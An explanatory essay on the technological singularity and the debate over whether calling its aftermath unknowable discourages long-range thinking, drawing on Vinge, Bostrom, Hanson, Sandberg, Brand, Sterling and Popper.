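# How calling a transformative event unpredictable can discourage long-range thinking about its consequences

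## The idea of an event that cannot be seen past

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that would follow from it. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form in the 1980s and 1990s. Writers disagree about whether, when, and how the event will happen. Many also believe that nobody living before it can know what the world will be like afterward. Critics argue that this belief is harmful because people who accept it stop asking what the event would bring.

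The dispute extends beyond machine intelligence to any transformative event, meaning one that would change human life so much that familiar patterns may no longer guide expectations. Everyone agrees that people know little about the aftermath of such an event. The unknowability claim is the stronger claim that people cannot know about the aftermath beforehand, however hard they study it. If that is right, it bears directly on long-range thinking, the practice of considering consequences decades or more ahead when deciding what to do now.

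### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and early computing, died in February 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people's lives and dealings could not go on in their familiar form.

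That sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, not a quotation, and later readers have found more in it than it contains. It doesn't mention a superhuman machine, and it follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity's interests might change and its scientific curiosity might end. It also doesn't limit what anyone can foresee, since saying that human affairs could not continue in their present form is itself a vague prediction. Von Neumann was a keen forecaster. According to Ulam, he guessed mostly correctly about the politics that led to the Second World War and the course of the fighting, but made one bad mistake in expecting another calamity almost immediately afterwards.

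Vinge centred the idea on superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* includes an extract, in which Vinge compared the coming change in intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which nobody can see into, and wrote that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding".

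Vinge gave the full argument ten years later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join a person closely to a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge argued that such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale, which would speed it up again. He found the core of this reasoning in the British statistician I. J. Good, who had observed in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design better machines than people can. Good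 called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used an analogy to argue from the speed of change to our ignorance of what would follow. Natural selection solves problems by trying solutions out in the world, which is slow. Humans try them out in their heads and can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He therefore defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or a day after it, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

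Vinge was not consistent about how much this ruled out. The 1993 essay discusses the aftermath at some length, including the possibilities that humans go extinct, that human-like minds do menial work inside larger ones, and, most kindly, that humans become their own successors. Vinge also suggested that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about minds superior to ours in kind, and not just faster. But when Kelly (1995) asked him what the term meant, in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary*, he answered that he used it because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". This is a stronger claim than his line about discarding old models, which leaves open the possibility that someone might find new ones.

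### What the black hole stands for

In *The Singularity*, Stewart Brand (1999), a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, explains the physics behind the metaphor. A sufficiently massive star collapses at the end of its life into something so dense that not even light can escape. The event horizon is where light and everything else disappears from outside view, and the singularity is the anomaly at the centre. Brand quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who says that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" fail at the singularity.

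A horizon hides facts that may be ordinary, because no signal from behind it reaches an outsider, whereas at a singularity the theory itself stops giving answers. Vinge's 1983 comparison was with the centre of the black hole, but later writers have often preferred the horizon. For example, *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry by steven0461 in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the name for the view that the results of superintelligence would be unpredictable in a qualitatively different way from those of other technologies.

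Mathematicians use the word too, for a point at which a function is undefined or runs off to infinity, and a small calculation shows how a forecast can reach one. Suppose the power of some technology doubles in a year, doubles again in the next six months, again in the three months after that, and so on, each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years.

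The formula therefore fits infinitely many doublings into two years and gives no value for the end of the second year. (Growth that doubles once a year forever becomes enormous, but it has a finite value on every date.) No real technology becomes infinitely powerful, so the formula must have stopped describing the world by the end of the second year. This doesn't show whether some other model would do better.

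Vinge's fiction presents the same idea. Brand retells the plot of *Across Realtime*, whose characters spend a period sealed off from time and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. Piecing together the records, they learn that innovations that once took years had been taking months and then days, after which the records stop. They call what happened the Singularity, a place where "extrapolation breaks down" and only new models will work. Crucially, they add that these models are beyond human intelligence. Brad Templeton, who once interviewed Vinge, explains the term in much the same way in *Vernor Vinge, the greatest SF writer, 1944-2024*. He describes a discontinuity in understanding, which arises because people living before the singularity lack the mental tools to understand what follows.

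The metaphor is inexact in one respect. People infer even the near future from regularities they trust, rather than seeing it as an astronomer sees a star. Saying that an event "cannot be seen past" can therefore only mean that every available inference about what follows it fails.

Some leaders of the AI industry now use the image of an event horizon without suggesting that we can't see past it. Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his post *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" and then described the 2030s. Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

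### The science-fiction writers' wall

Vinge's first example of the effect came from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, which aims to stay within what science allows, try to tell specific stories about all that technology may do. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that during the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s these writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. By 1993 Vinge thought that even interplanetary empires, and not only galactic ones, belonged to beings beyond the human. He expected people in other creative fields to run into the same difficulty, and had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

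In the early 1960s, Vernor Vinge told Salon (1999), it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for 20 or 30 years. By the end of the 1990s it was no longer easy, and he said the accelerating pace of events had forced him to change direction. He avoided having to see past the event by setting his 1999 novel, *A Deepness in the Sky*, in a spacefaring future where computers had not become sentient.

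This evidence is only suggestive. It is one writer's report of what he and unnamed colleagues felt, and it concerns an unusually demanding kind of foresight. A novelist has to give characters intelligible motives, conversations and daily routines. Someone who cannot do that for a world of superhuman minds might still be able to make some true general claims about it.

### Three claims under one word

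By the late 1990s the term had gathered several meanings, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, tried to pull them apart. He found three claims that people ran together:

- Verticality: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: minds of greater-than-human intelligence come into existence.
- Unpredictability: knowledge of the world after the singularity cannot be had beforehand. This is the unknowability claim.

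Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but had not made clear which belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and Unpredictability turned out false, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal but worth settling, so that people would not talk past one another. It remains unsettled, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction still defines the singularity as a point at which technology accelerates "off the map" into unpredictable regions, which makes a predictable singularity a contradiction in terms.

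Superintelligence could arrive without extreme speed. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years whose beginning and end might be debatable. Progress can also speed up considerably without superintelligence. Bostrom expected that mature nanotechnology, the manufacture of things molecule by molecule, would bring very fast progress by present standards even if no mind were cleverer than ours. He did not think this would amount to a singularity, because designing complex machines would still be a huge task.

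The most important case is one where Verticality and Superintelligence hold but Unpredictability fails. Imagine a machine far more capable than any mathematician, whose only aim is to prove theorems, and suppose that within a month of starting it has proved hundreds of conjectures that people had failed to prove for a century. The change is very fast and the intelligence is superhuman. Nobody could have written out the proofs in advance, but anyone who knew the machine's aim could have predicted that there would be a great many new proofs after a month. People may or may not be able to know the aims of a real superintelligence, but the example shows that Unpredictability does not follow from the other two claims and needs a separate argument.

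The claim that the aftermath is unpredictable is also easy to overstate, because it denies that people can know anything about the aftermath. A single well-founded prediction, even a minor one, would refute it. A weaker claim, that people can foresee only a few broad features and none of the detail, would still stand and would fit most of what the science-fiction writers reported.

### Sandberg's three versions

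Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to take people beyond their biological limits), distinguished between pictures of the event itself, whereas Bostrom distinguished between claims that might all be true of one event. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", reported Sandberg's scheme.

In the Transcension, people become more than human by augmenting themselves or by uploading, which means transferring a mind to a computer. The concept itself makes these successors unknowable, because they are completely different from us.

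The Inflexion Point is a more modest idea, and nothing in it makes the aftermath impossible to foresee. It assumes that progress follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off towards a ceiling. The inflexion point is where the climb is steepest, and on the simplest such curve it falls exactly halfway to the ceiling. Yearly gains grow until that point and shrink afterwards. People living before it would feel change constantly quickening, much as Vinge's writers did, but a slowdown would follow.

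Sandberg's remaining version, the Wall or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange. Broderick acknowledged that this resembles the Transcension but insisted that the two differ. The Wall is a side effect of our ignorance and doesn't imply that anyone beyond it will have left humanity behind or rewritten the laws of physics. Its date also depends on the forecaster. Someone in 1900 would place it at a different date than someone in 2000, and better methods might move it later. Better methods could not do this for the Transcension if its successors really are unknowable. Sandberg judged the Transcension the most dangerous of the three versions, partly because so many discussions of it stopped at the claim that what follows is unknowable.

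## The argument that calling an event unpredictable stops inquiry

Sandberg wrote that saying "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world" ends all further inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does for Christians and other believers. He also worried that people too easily treat the Transcension as destiny, and that many who think it all-powerful and inevitable come to feel helpless. Believing the event inevitable is different from believing its aftermath unknowable. Someone can think the aftermath unknowable but hold that human choices will decide whether the event ever happens, or think the event inevitable and have detailed opinions about what follows. Later versions of the complaint often treat the two beliefs as one.

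According to Sandberg's web page about the singularity, transhumanists usually built unpredictability into its definition. This was part of the trouble, and Bostrom (1997) objected to it in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to a mailing list. Dan Clemmensen had called the singularity the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that, by that definition, the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if everything else in the world looked just like one.

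### The 1998 exchange

A year later the critics put the complaint to Vinge. Robin Hanson, an American economist, thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists. Sandberg was among the 13, but his comment dealt with how technology spreads. Broderick brought Sandberg's remark about the will of God into the debate by quoting it at length, and Hanson quoted it again.

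Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because doing so "really does tend to create a mental block". He added that someone convinced of Unpredictability has no means of anticipating how present actions will affect the post-singularity world, and so has no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way. This second problem does not require a mental block, because a person may reason clearly from a belief in Unpredictability to the conclusion that trying to steer the outcome is pointless. Bostrom considered that belief false, because he thought people would create the superintelligence and so should be able to influence what it values.

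Hanson argued that the word "unknowable" had kept "a great many smart future-oriented people" from thinking seriously beyond a certain point. He also blamed social pressure, saying that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for attempting such analysis. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans and to disavow the "opaque wall". He was sure Vinge did not really believe in it, because Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what things would be like after the singularity.

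Hanson gave no examples of these rebukes, but a comment by another participant, Damien Sullivan, seems to contain one: "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend. Get the picture?" (The Powers are superhuman minds.) Sullivan had first written the comment for the Extropians list, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's strong advocacy. In this case the rebuke led to an argument rather than ending the discussion. Sullivan answered that he did not get the picture, and that he had seen nothing to show that belief in thoughts humans are intrinsically unable to understand was more than religious faith.

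Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, described another argument that stops inquiry. People often asserted that once superintelligent machines had taken over, anything the laws of physics allow would become possible. Some concluded that trying to make predictions was pointless and used this to justify not thinking about the future any further. Nielsen called this view the Defeatist Hypothesis. He distinguished it from the Incomprehensibility Hypothesis, which holds that nobody can predict anything beyond the arrival of such machines. A defeatist need only think that superhuman minds will have too many options for any forecast to narrow down, even if the minds themselves are not strange. Nielsen found both hypotheses far too pessimistic. Even if everything that physics allows does become possible, he pointed out, people have a poor understanding of what physics allows, and finding out would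 take a great deal of work.

Peter McCluskey blamed the word "singularity" for discouraging realistic thinking. He thought the idea helped ordinary people, because it led them to expect change to follow an S-shaped course instead of a straight line. But he thought the word's mathematical connotations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to replace the S with a sudden vertical jump. He proposed renaming the event "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence" but noticed its religious associations. Sandberg probably did not welcome "the transcension", which was his own name for the version he thought most dangerous. McCluskey's complaint only partly supports the others, because it concerns how suddenly people expect the change to come, not whether they can know what follows.

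Broderick put the stakes most plainly when he wrote that if people postpone analysing the path to the event, they will lose the chance to stay in control. But he had in mind people who postpone because the subject seems too frightening or too silly. Either feeling could produce all the neglect that the critics observed, even if nobody had called the event "unknowable".

Yudkowsky's own comment is awkward for the critics, whose account implies that he should have been passive. He was then a young enthusiast for building superhuman AI, though he later became one of the best-known voices warning against it. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, and admitted that he could not model the event. Yet he wanted to bring it about, and said that the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts was a target date, not a prediction. Clemmensen,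 who had made unpredictability part of his definition, also wanted people to precipitate the singularity before anyone could design "evil goo", a destructive nanotechnology. But Yudkowsky had given up judging the result for himself, because he trusted the superintelligences to work out what was good better than people could. His example suggests that the unknowability claim can leave people eager to reach the event but incurious about what it will bring.

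### Vinge's answers

Vinge opened his replies by reducing his position to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a much weaker claim than his 1995 remark that things would be completely unknowable, because "less understandable" still allows some understanding.

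Vinge did not give up the stronger claim, however. He told Hanson that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could make an artificial mind equal to a human one, whereas this group mostly attacked unknowability. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, and Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against this. He now called unknowability a conjecture, and thought its mild form still very credible. Intuitively he still favoured the strong form, although over the last five or ten years he had come to find a level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human intellect, and might depend on vast unconscious processes to coordinate information for it. From outside, such a creature would be a lot like a human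 with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge found fairly imaginable.

Vinge quoted Hanson's request about the fans but did not act on it. He replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans in spite of his intuition. It was fun, and under a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". That concedes Hanson's practical point for a slow transition. Vinge hoped for one because it would be much safer, but he gave reasons to expect an extremely rapid change. He didn't explain why the importance of speculating should depend on speed. Presumably a slow transition leaves people time to act on their conclusions. But one could as easily argue that if the transition takes only days, people must do all their useful thinking before it starts.

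The open discussion, which survives in a selection of posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), did not get much further. Hanson complained that lots of people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. On 16 September Vinge wrote that his two points did not specify the post-human environment at all. He liked to speculate about it, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so". He called betting on the outcome foolish, but said he would bet first on a very hard takeoff and second on no singularity. Within the hour Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle". He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a specific concept to defend, when Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Four days later Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, wrote that he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin to discover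 what would really happen, and found that superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

The debate did not settle whether the aftermath is unknowable, but it showed that Vinge held this view as an intuition and would argue only for the milder version. Any fan who cited him to end a discussion was relying on a stronger claim than he was prepared to defend.

Nine years later, Vinge came closer to saying what his critics had accused him of saying. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk at the Long Now Foundation's seminar on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) wrote that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. He said this "almost by definition, makes long-term thinking an impractical thing in a Singularity future". But if the singularity did not happen, he wrote, planning beyond the next fifty years could have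 great practical importance. He therefore devoted the talk to futures without a singularity, and drew charts that ran tens of thousands of years ahead.

Vinge still thought about the long run, but he had shifted his attention to futures where he believed such thinking could be useful. Yet he still regarded the singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, so he excused people from thinking about the future he most expected. He was less dismissive in an interview the following year, which appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He said there that what humanity does is clearly important to the outcome, especially if the transition takes years. He might be right that people cannot understand things smarter than themselves, but this could be moot if people became smarter on the way.

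### Haste and passivity

In August 1999, Brand extended the complaint from a circle of enthusiasts to society at large. He argued that the prospect of a singularity changes behaviour whether or not one ever occurs. People already spoke of the near future in months instead of years, and of the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries. They treated what may happen decades from now "as not just unknown, but unknowable". Under such conditions, he argued, people glorify speed, treat haste as a virtue instead of a vice, and see conduct they might once have called reckless as "swift and decisive action".

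Brand did not explain how an unknowable future leads to haste, but the link is easy to infer. The benefits of caution mostly come later. If people can know nothing about that later time, they can weigh only the visible advantage of getting there first. Both the helplessness Sandberg feared and the recklessness Brand feared would follow if people stopped considering distant consequences.

This is thin evidence, because Brand offered no figures and named no one whose behaviour had changed. He was also writing at the height of the dot-com boom, when investors paid well for speed and people had good reason to talk in terms of months. An observer could not tell from such talk whether the idea of the singularity had shortened anyone's time horizon or had appealed to people who were already in a hurry. Brand himself thought people could influence the event. He assumed that they would somehow dodge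 or finesse it, and thought that one way to do so was to warn about it early and begin to build in correctives.

The Long Now Foundation made this complaint in its unsigned announcement of a June 2004 talk on the subject by the American science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling. The Foundation wrote that one reason lots of people don't want to think long term is that they expect technology to make the world unrecognisable in a few years, and unimaginable after that. Long-term thinking then "must be either impossible or irrelevant". It is impossible if nobody can know anything about the aftermath, and irrelevant if nothing people do now will affect it. A good forecast might persuade someone who thinks long-term thinking is impossible, but it would not persuade someone who thinks it is irrelevant.

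Judging by the quotations in the Foundation's summary of the talk, Sterling's own target was complacency. Believers in the singularity "don't have to work very hard", he said, because the self-feeding cascade of progress mesmerises them. He mimicked them asking why they should bother to motivate voters, raise funds or persuade the press when they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph". This passivity comes from a feeling of inevitability, which Sandberg had traced to a sense of destiny. In 1998 Vinge told Yudkowsky that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" to the case that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, but warned that this combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true.

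Sterling also sorted people by their reaction to the singularity. He found five groups:

- people who don't know and don't care, who are most people;
- transhumanists who look forward to becoming superhuman;
- passive believers, whom he called "the Rapture of the Nerds";
- frightened believers in an apocalypse, a dwindling group;
- resisters, who want to give up selected technologies.

Only one of these groups is passive because of what it believes about the singularity. The largest group has never thought about the singularity, so the idea can't be what keeps its members from thinking ahead. Sterling's list is therefore hard to reconcile with the announcement of his own talk, which said that one reason "lots of people" avoid the long term is that they expect an unimaginable future. If he was right about the sizes of the groups, the complaint applies to few people, though they include people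 who build the technology.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers set the complaint out formally. Put together, their remarks make the following argument:

1. People declare that the aftermath of a transformative event is unknowable.
2. Those who hear this infer that nothing useful can be thought or done about the aftermath.
3. They stop considering it.
4. The aftermath is in fact partly knowable and partly open to influence.
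5. Therefore the declaration causes neglect that people could have avoided.

Premise 1 is a matter of record, since Vinge and Clemmensen both said such things. Premises 2 and 3 are psychological, because they describe what hearers conclude and then do. Premise 2 also raises the logical question of whether the inference is a good one, but the complaint does not depend on the answer, because bad reasoning can discourage people as effectively as good reasoning. Premise 4 is a claim about the world and about what people can find out, and its first half contradicts the unknowability claim.

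The authors assert different parts of this:

| Author | 1. Declared unknowable | 2. Nothing useful to think or do | 3. People stop | 4. Partly knowable, partly open to influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Yes | Helplessness, from a sense of destiny | Yes, inquiry ends | Not in the passage quoted |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes, and it would follow | Yes, a "mental block" | Both |
| Hanson | Yes | Not stated | Yes, and fans enforce it | Knowable |
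| Nielsen | Yes | Yes, prediction seems pointless | Yes, for some | Knowable |
| McCluskey | No, he blames the word's connotations | Not stated | Less realistic thinking | Not stated |
| Brand | Yes | Not stated | Short horizons and haste | Open to influence |
| Long Now announcement | Nearly ("unimaginable") | "Impossible or irrelevant" | Yes | Not stated |
| Sterling | Not stated | No, he blames inevitability | Some turn passive | Both |

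Bostrom comes closest to making the whole argument. He is also the only one who says that the inference in premise 2 would be correct if the unknowability claim were true, so he faults the claim rather than the people who act on it.

Premise 3 is the most widely endorsed premise, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Each author reports an impression, often of people he knew, and none of them counted cases. Hanson's exchange is some evidence against his claim, because several of the future-oriented people who answered his invitation were willing to say what the aftermath might be like. However, people who accept such an invitation are the least likely to have a mental block. The conclusion also requires that people would have thought about the aftermath if nobody had told them it was unknowable, since otherwise the declaration didn't cause the neglect. Many would not have, because they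 are afraid or embarrassed, or because the subject is hard and nobody pays them to study it.

A defender of the unknowability claim can reply more simply that a discouraging claim may still be true. If people can neither know nor influence anything about the aftermath, those who stop studying it spare themselves useless work, and the fans who rebuked others gave sound advice. The word "avoided" in the conclusion therefore depends entirely on premise 4. Bostrom and Hanson seem to have recognized this, since both spent far more of their comments arguing that people can know something about the world after the singularity than complaining about those who had stopped trying.

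## What can be known about the aftermath

People call a coin toss, next year's oil price and the plans of a superhuman mind "unpredictable", and they mean something different each time. Before asking whether the aftermath is unpredictable, one has to specify which part of it and what degree of unpredictability one means.

### Degrees and objects of unpredictability

Unpredictability comes in degrees, here from the mildest to the most severe:

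- Known probabilities: nobody can say how a fair die will land, but each face has one chance in six.
- Unknown probabilities: a person drawing from a bag of red and black balls knows the possible colours but not the mix.
- Deep uncertainty: people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Forecasts of what cheap machine labour would do to wages are like this, because they depend on disputed theories of the economy.
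- Possibilities nobody has thought of: the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. No tenth-century ruler could have put computer viruses on a list of threats.
- Unknowability in principle: no amount of study beforehand would supply the answer.

The claim that the aftermath is unknowable asserts the most severe degree of unpredictability, which is hard to establish but does occur. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or roughly 244 million, which turns an atom-sized error into one as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than that, so even a superintelligence could not predict its path beyond about twelve bounces. Yet anyone can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom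 of the table.

People might want to predict when the event will come, which actions superhuman minds will take, which outcomes will result, or what life will be like then. A person can know little about one of these and a lot about another. For example, someone may know that a rotten tree will fall on the shed without knowing which year.

During the 1998 exchange, the argument shifted from what can be known about the aftermath to when the transformation would happen. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge's milder wording had mostly satisfied him and that the central issue was now timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might appear within a billion years and that the world they would bring is very hard to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that the machines would probably appear within decades and that the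 transformation itself would take only a few years. People can disagree about the date and still agree about how much anyone can know of the aftermath, and a forecaster who gets the date badly wrong may still be right about what follows.

It is probably hardest to know what living in the aftermath will be like. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. In his account, reprinted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, the magazine editor John Campbell wrote in his rejection letter, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Bostrom accepted a version of this claim. He wrote that even if people knew the universe would come to contain as much pleasure as possible, they might be unable to grasp intuitively what that pleasure felt like. He thought posthumans might in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but that we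 could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

Nielsen proposed that an event is predictable to the extent that we give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made his victory very likely, so the result was largely predictable.

The answer to Nielsen's test depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose someone throws a fair die 1,000 times. Every sequence of faces is equally likely, so the sequence is completely unpredictable. The total, however, averages 3,500 with a standard deviation of about 54, and will fall between 3,390 and 3,610 roughly nineteen times in twenty. The probabilities also need some support in evidence, since a person can have unequal expectations out of prejudice. With these two provisos, the unknowability claim is easy to refute.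 A good reason to think it more likely than not that superhuman machines will use energy would be enough.

### The goldfish and the butterfly

Vinge makes his favourite argument in the interview *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). He says that past inventions had many unexpected consequences, but people could understand them. If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, he would come up to speed in a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. Vinge thinks that creating minds more intelligent than ours would put us in the goldfish's position. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

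Vinge draws a conclusion about what we can know from a comparison about what we can understand. Twain could understand the modern world if someone explained it to him, but that doesn't mean he could have described it in 1900. Conversely, sailors predicted the tides for centuries before anybody understood gravity. So even if we could understand the aftermath no better than a goldfish understands our world, we might still be able to predict part of it.

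Hanson rejected the comparison of people to goldfish. He thought Vinge was ranking creatures on a single scale and assuming that none can understand those far above it. In Hanson's view, how well one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. People, who have general language, can think abstractly, and goldfish apparently cannot. He noted that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. An individual can handle only so much complexity, but groups already run systems that no member could manage alone.

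This is a good reason to reject the goldfish analogy as a proof, but a weaker reason for confidence about the aftermath. A million-page explanation may be intelligible in principle but useless to any reader, and before the event there is nobody to write it. Hanson anticipated this objection, arguing that people could develop the necessary concepts themselves, and cited how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought. But those researchers started from physics that was already decades old.

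Vinge also concedes that how unknowable the future is depends on the observer's intelligence. A friend in robotics told him that the future would not be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence". If people's minds improve along the way, those alive at each stage may understand the next one. That doesn't help people who have to plan now, before their minds have improved.

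Hanson pictured the view ahead fading "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. Vinge called Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which runs from the 2010s to the 2070s, probably the most courageous walk into the singularity. According to Vinge, Stross said that by the end he was no longer seriously claiming that the real thing would be like his description. This fits Hanson's picture quite well, because Stross's confidence declined gradually. But a novelist can keep writing beyond what he knows, so the example shows how the future looks to an imaginative person, not how much of it he got right.

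Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, accepted for the sake of argument that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. In a post that Finney and colleagues preserve, he asked how well insects deal with people. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, and at its own level of detail that model often works on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them because some of the humans they meet want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done well out of living with humans. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to appreciating posthuman thought.

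The butterfly helps his case more than the louse does. Lice adapted to people over countless generations of living on them, and nobody living before the singularity will have had comparable experience of what comes after it. A butterfly's rule about large animals is older than humanity but also works on humans. People would need general rules like that, which still work on something new. But such rules sometimes fail. An instinct to flee from big moving things gives no protection against insecticide, and the insects we think of as thriving alongside us are the ones whose rules happened to work.

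### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general argument, which he aimed at Marxism and not at machines. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his name for the view that scientific laws of history let us foretell its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces the five steps in which he summed up his refutation:

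1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base historical predictions.
5. So historicists have misconceived their aim, and historicism collapses.

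Popper's argument depends on its second step. He thought this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, an engineer who had fully worked out in 1957 how the internet would operate would have made the discovery that year. Popper admitted that this is not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. As he states it, that result concerns a predictor's forecasts of itself, so applying it to people's forecasts of a mind better than their own would take some further argument.

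Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, nobody knows it now. A professor could similarly tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't answer questions they don't know the answers to. He would be right about any such questions, but he wouldn't have shown that the exam contains any. The objection is correct but barely weakens the argument here, because everyone in the dispute expects the singularity to bring many discoveries, and the critic expects the same of ordinary history.

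A more important point in the same article is that Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people can still predict that someone will make a certain kind of discovery, or what would happen if they did. At the start of the twentieth century, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

Popper wrote that his argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. He considered the argument compatible with predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, as economists do. The journalist Samuel Brittan went much further, writing that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology" in a notice that the publisher prints with it.

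Popper's argument applies with special force to the singularity, because forecasting becomes harder as more new knowledge intervenes, and Vinge expected developments once thought a million years away to arrive within a century. But the argument also applies to the next ten years, when scientists will learn things that nobody can anticipate, and few people think this is a reason to say nothing about that period. If it is a reason to say nothing about the aftermath of the singularity, that must be because of the amount of new knowledge involved, and Popper's argument provides no way to determine how much new knowledge would make forecasting futile.

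### Predicting a better mind

Another argument is that you can't always predict what a superintelligence would do. If you could, you could do the same things yourself, which would make you a superintelligence too. In the *Event Horizon Thesis* entry, steven0461 gives this argument and adds that it does not rule out all predictions.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned this argument into a formal impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as our inability "to precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its ultimate goals. His proof is by contradiction. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make them, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is by definition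 smarter than any person.

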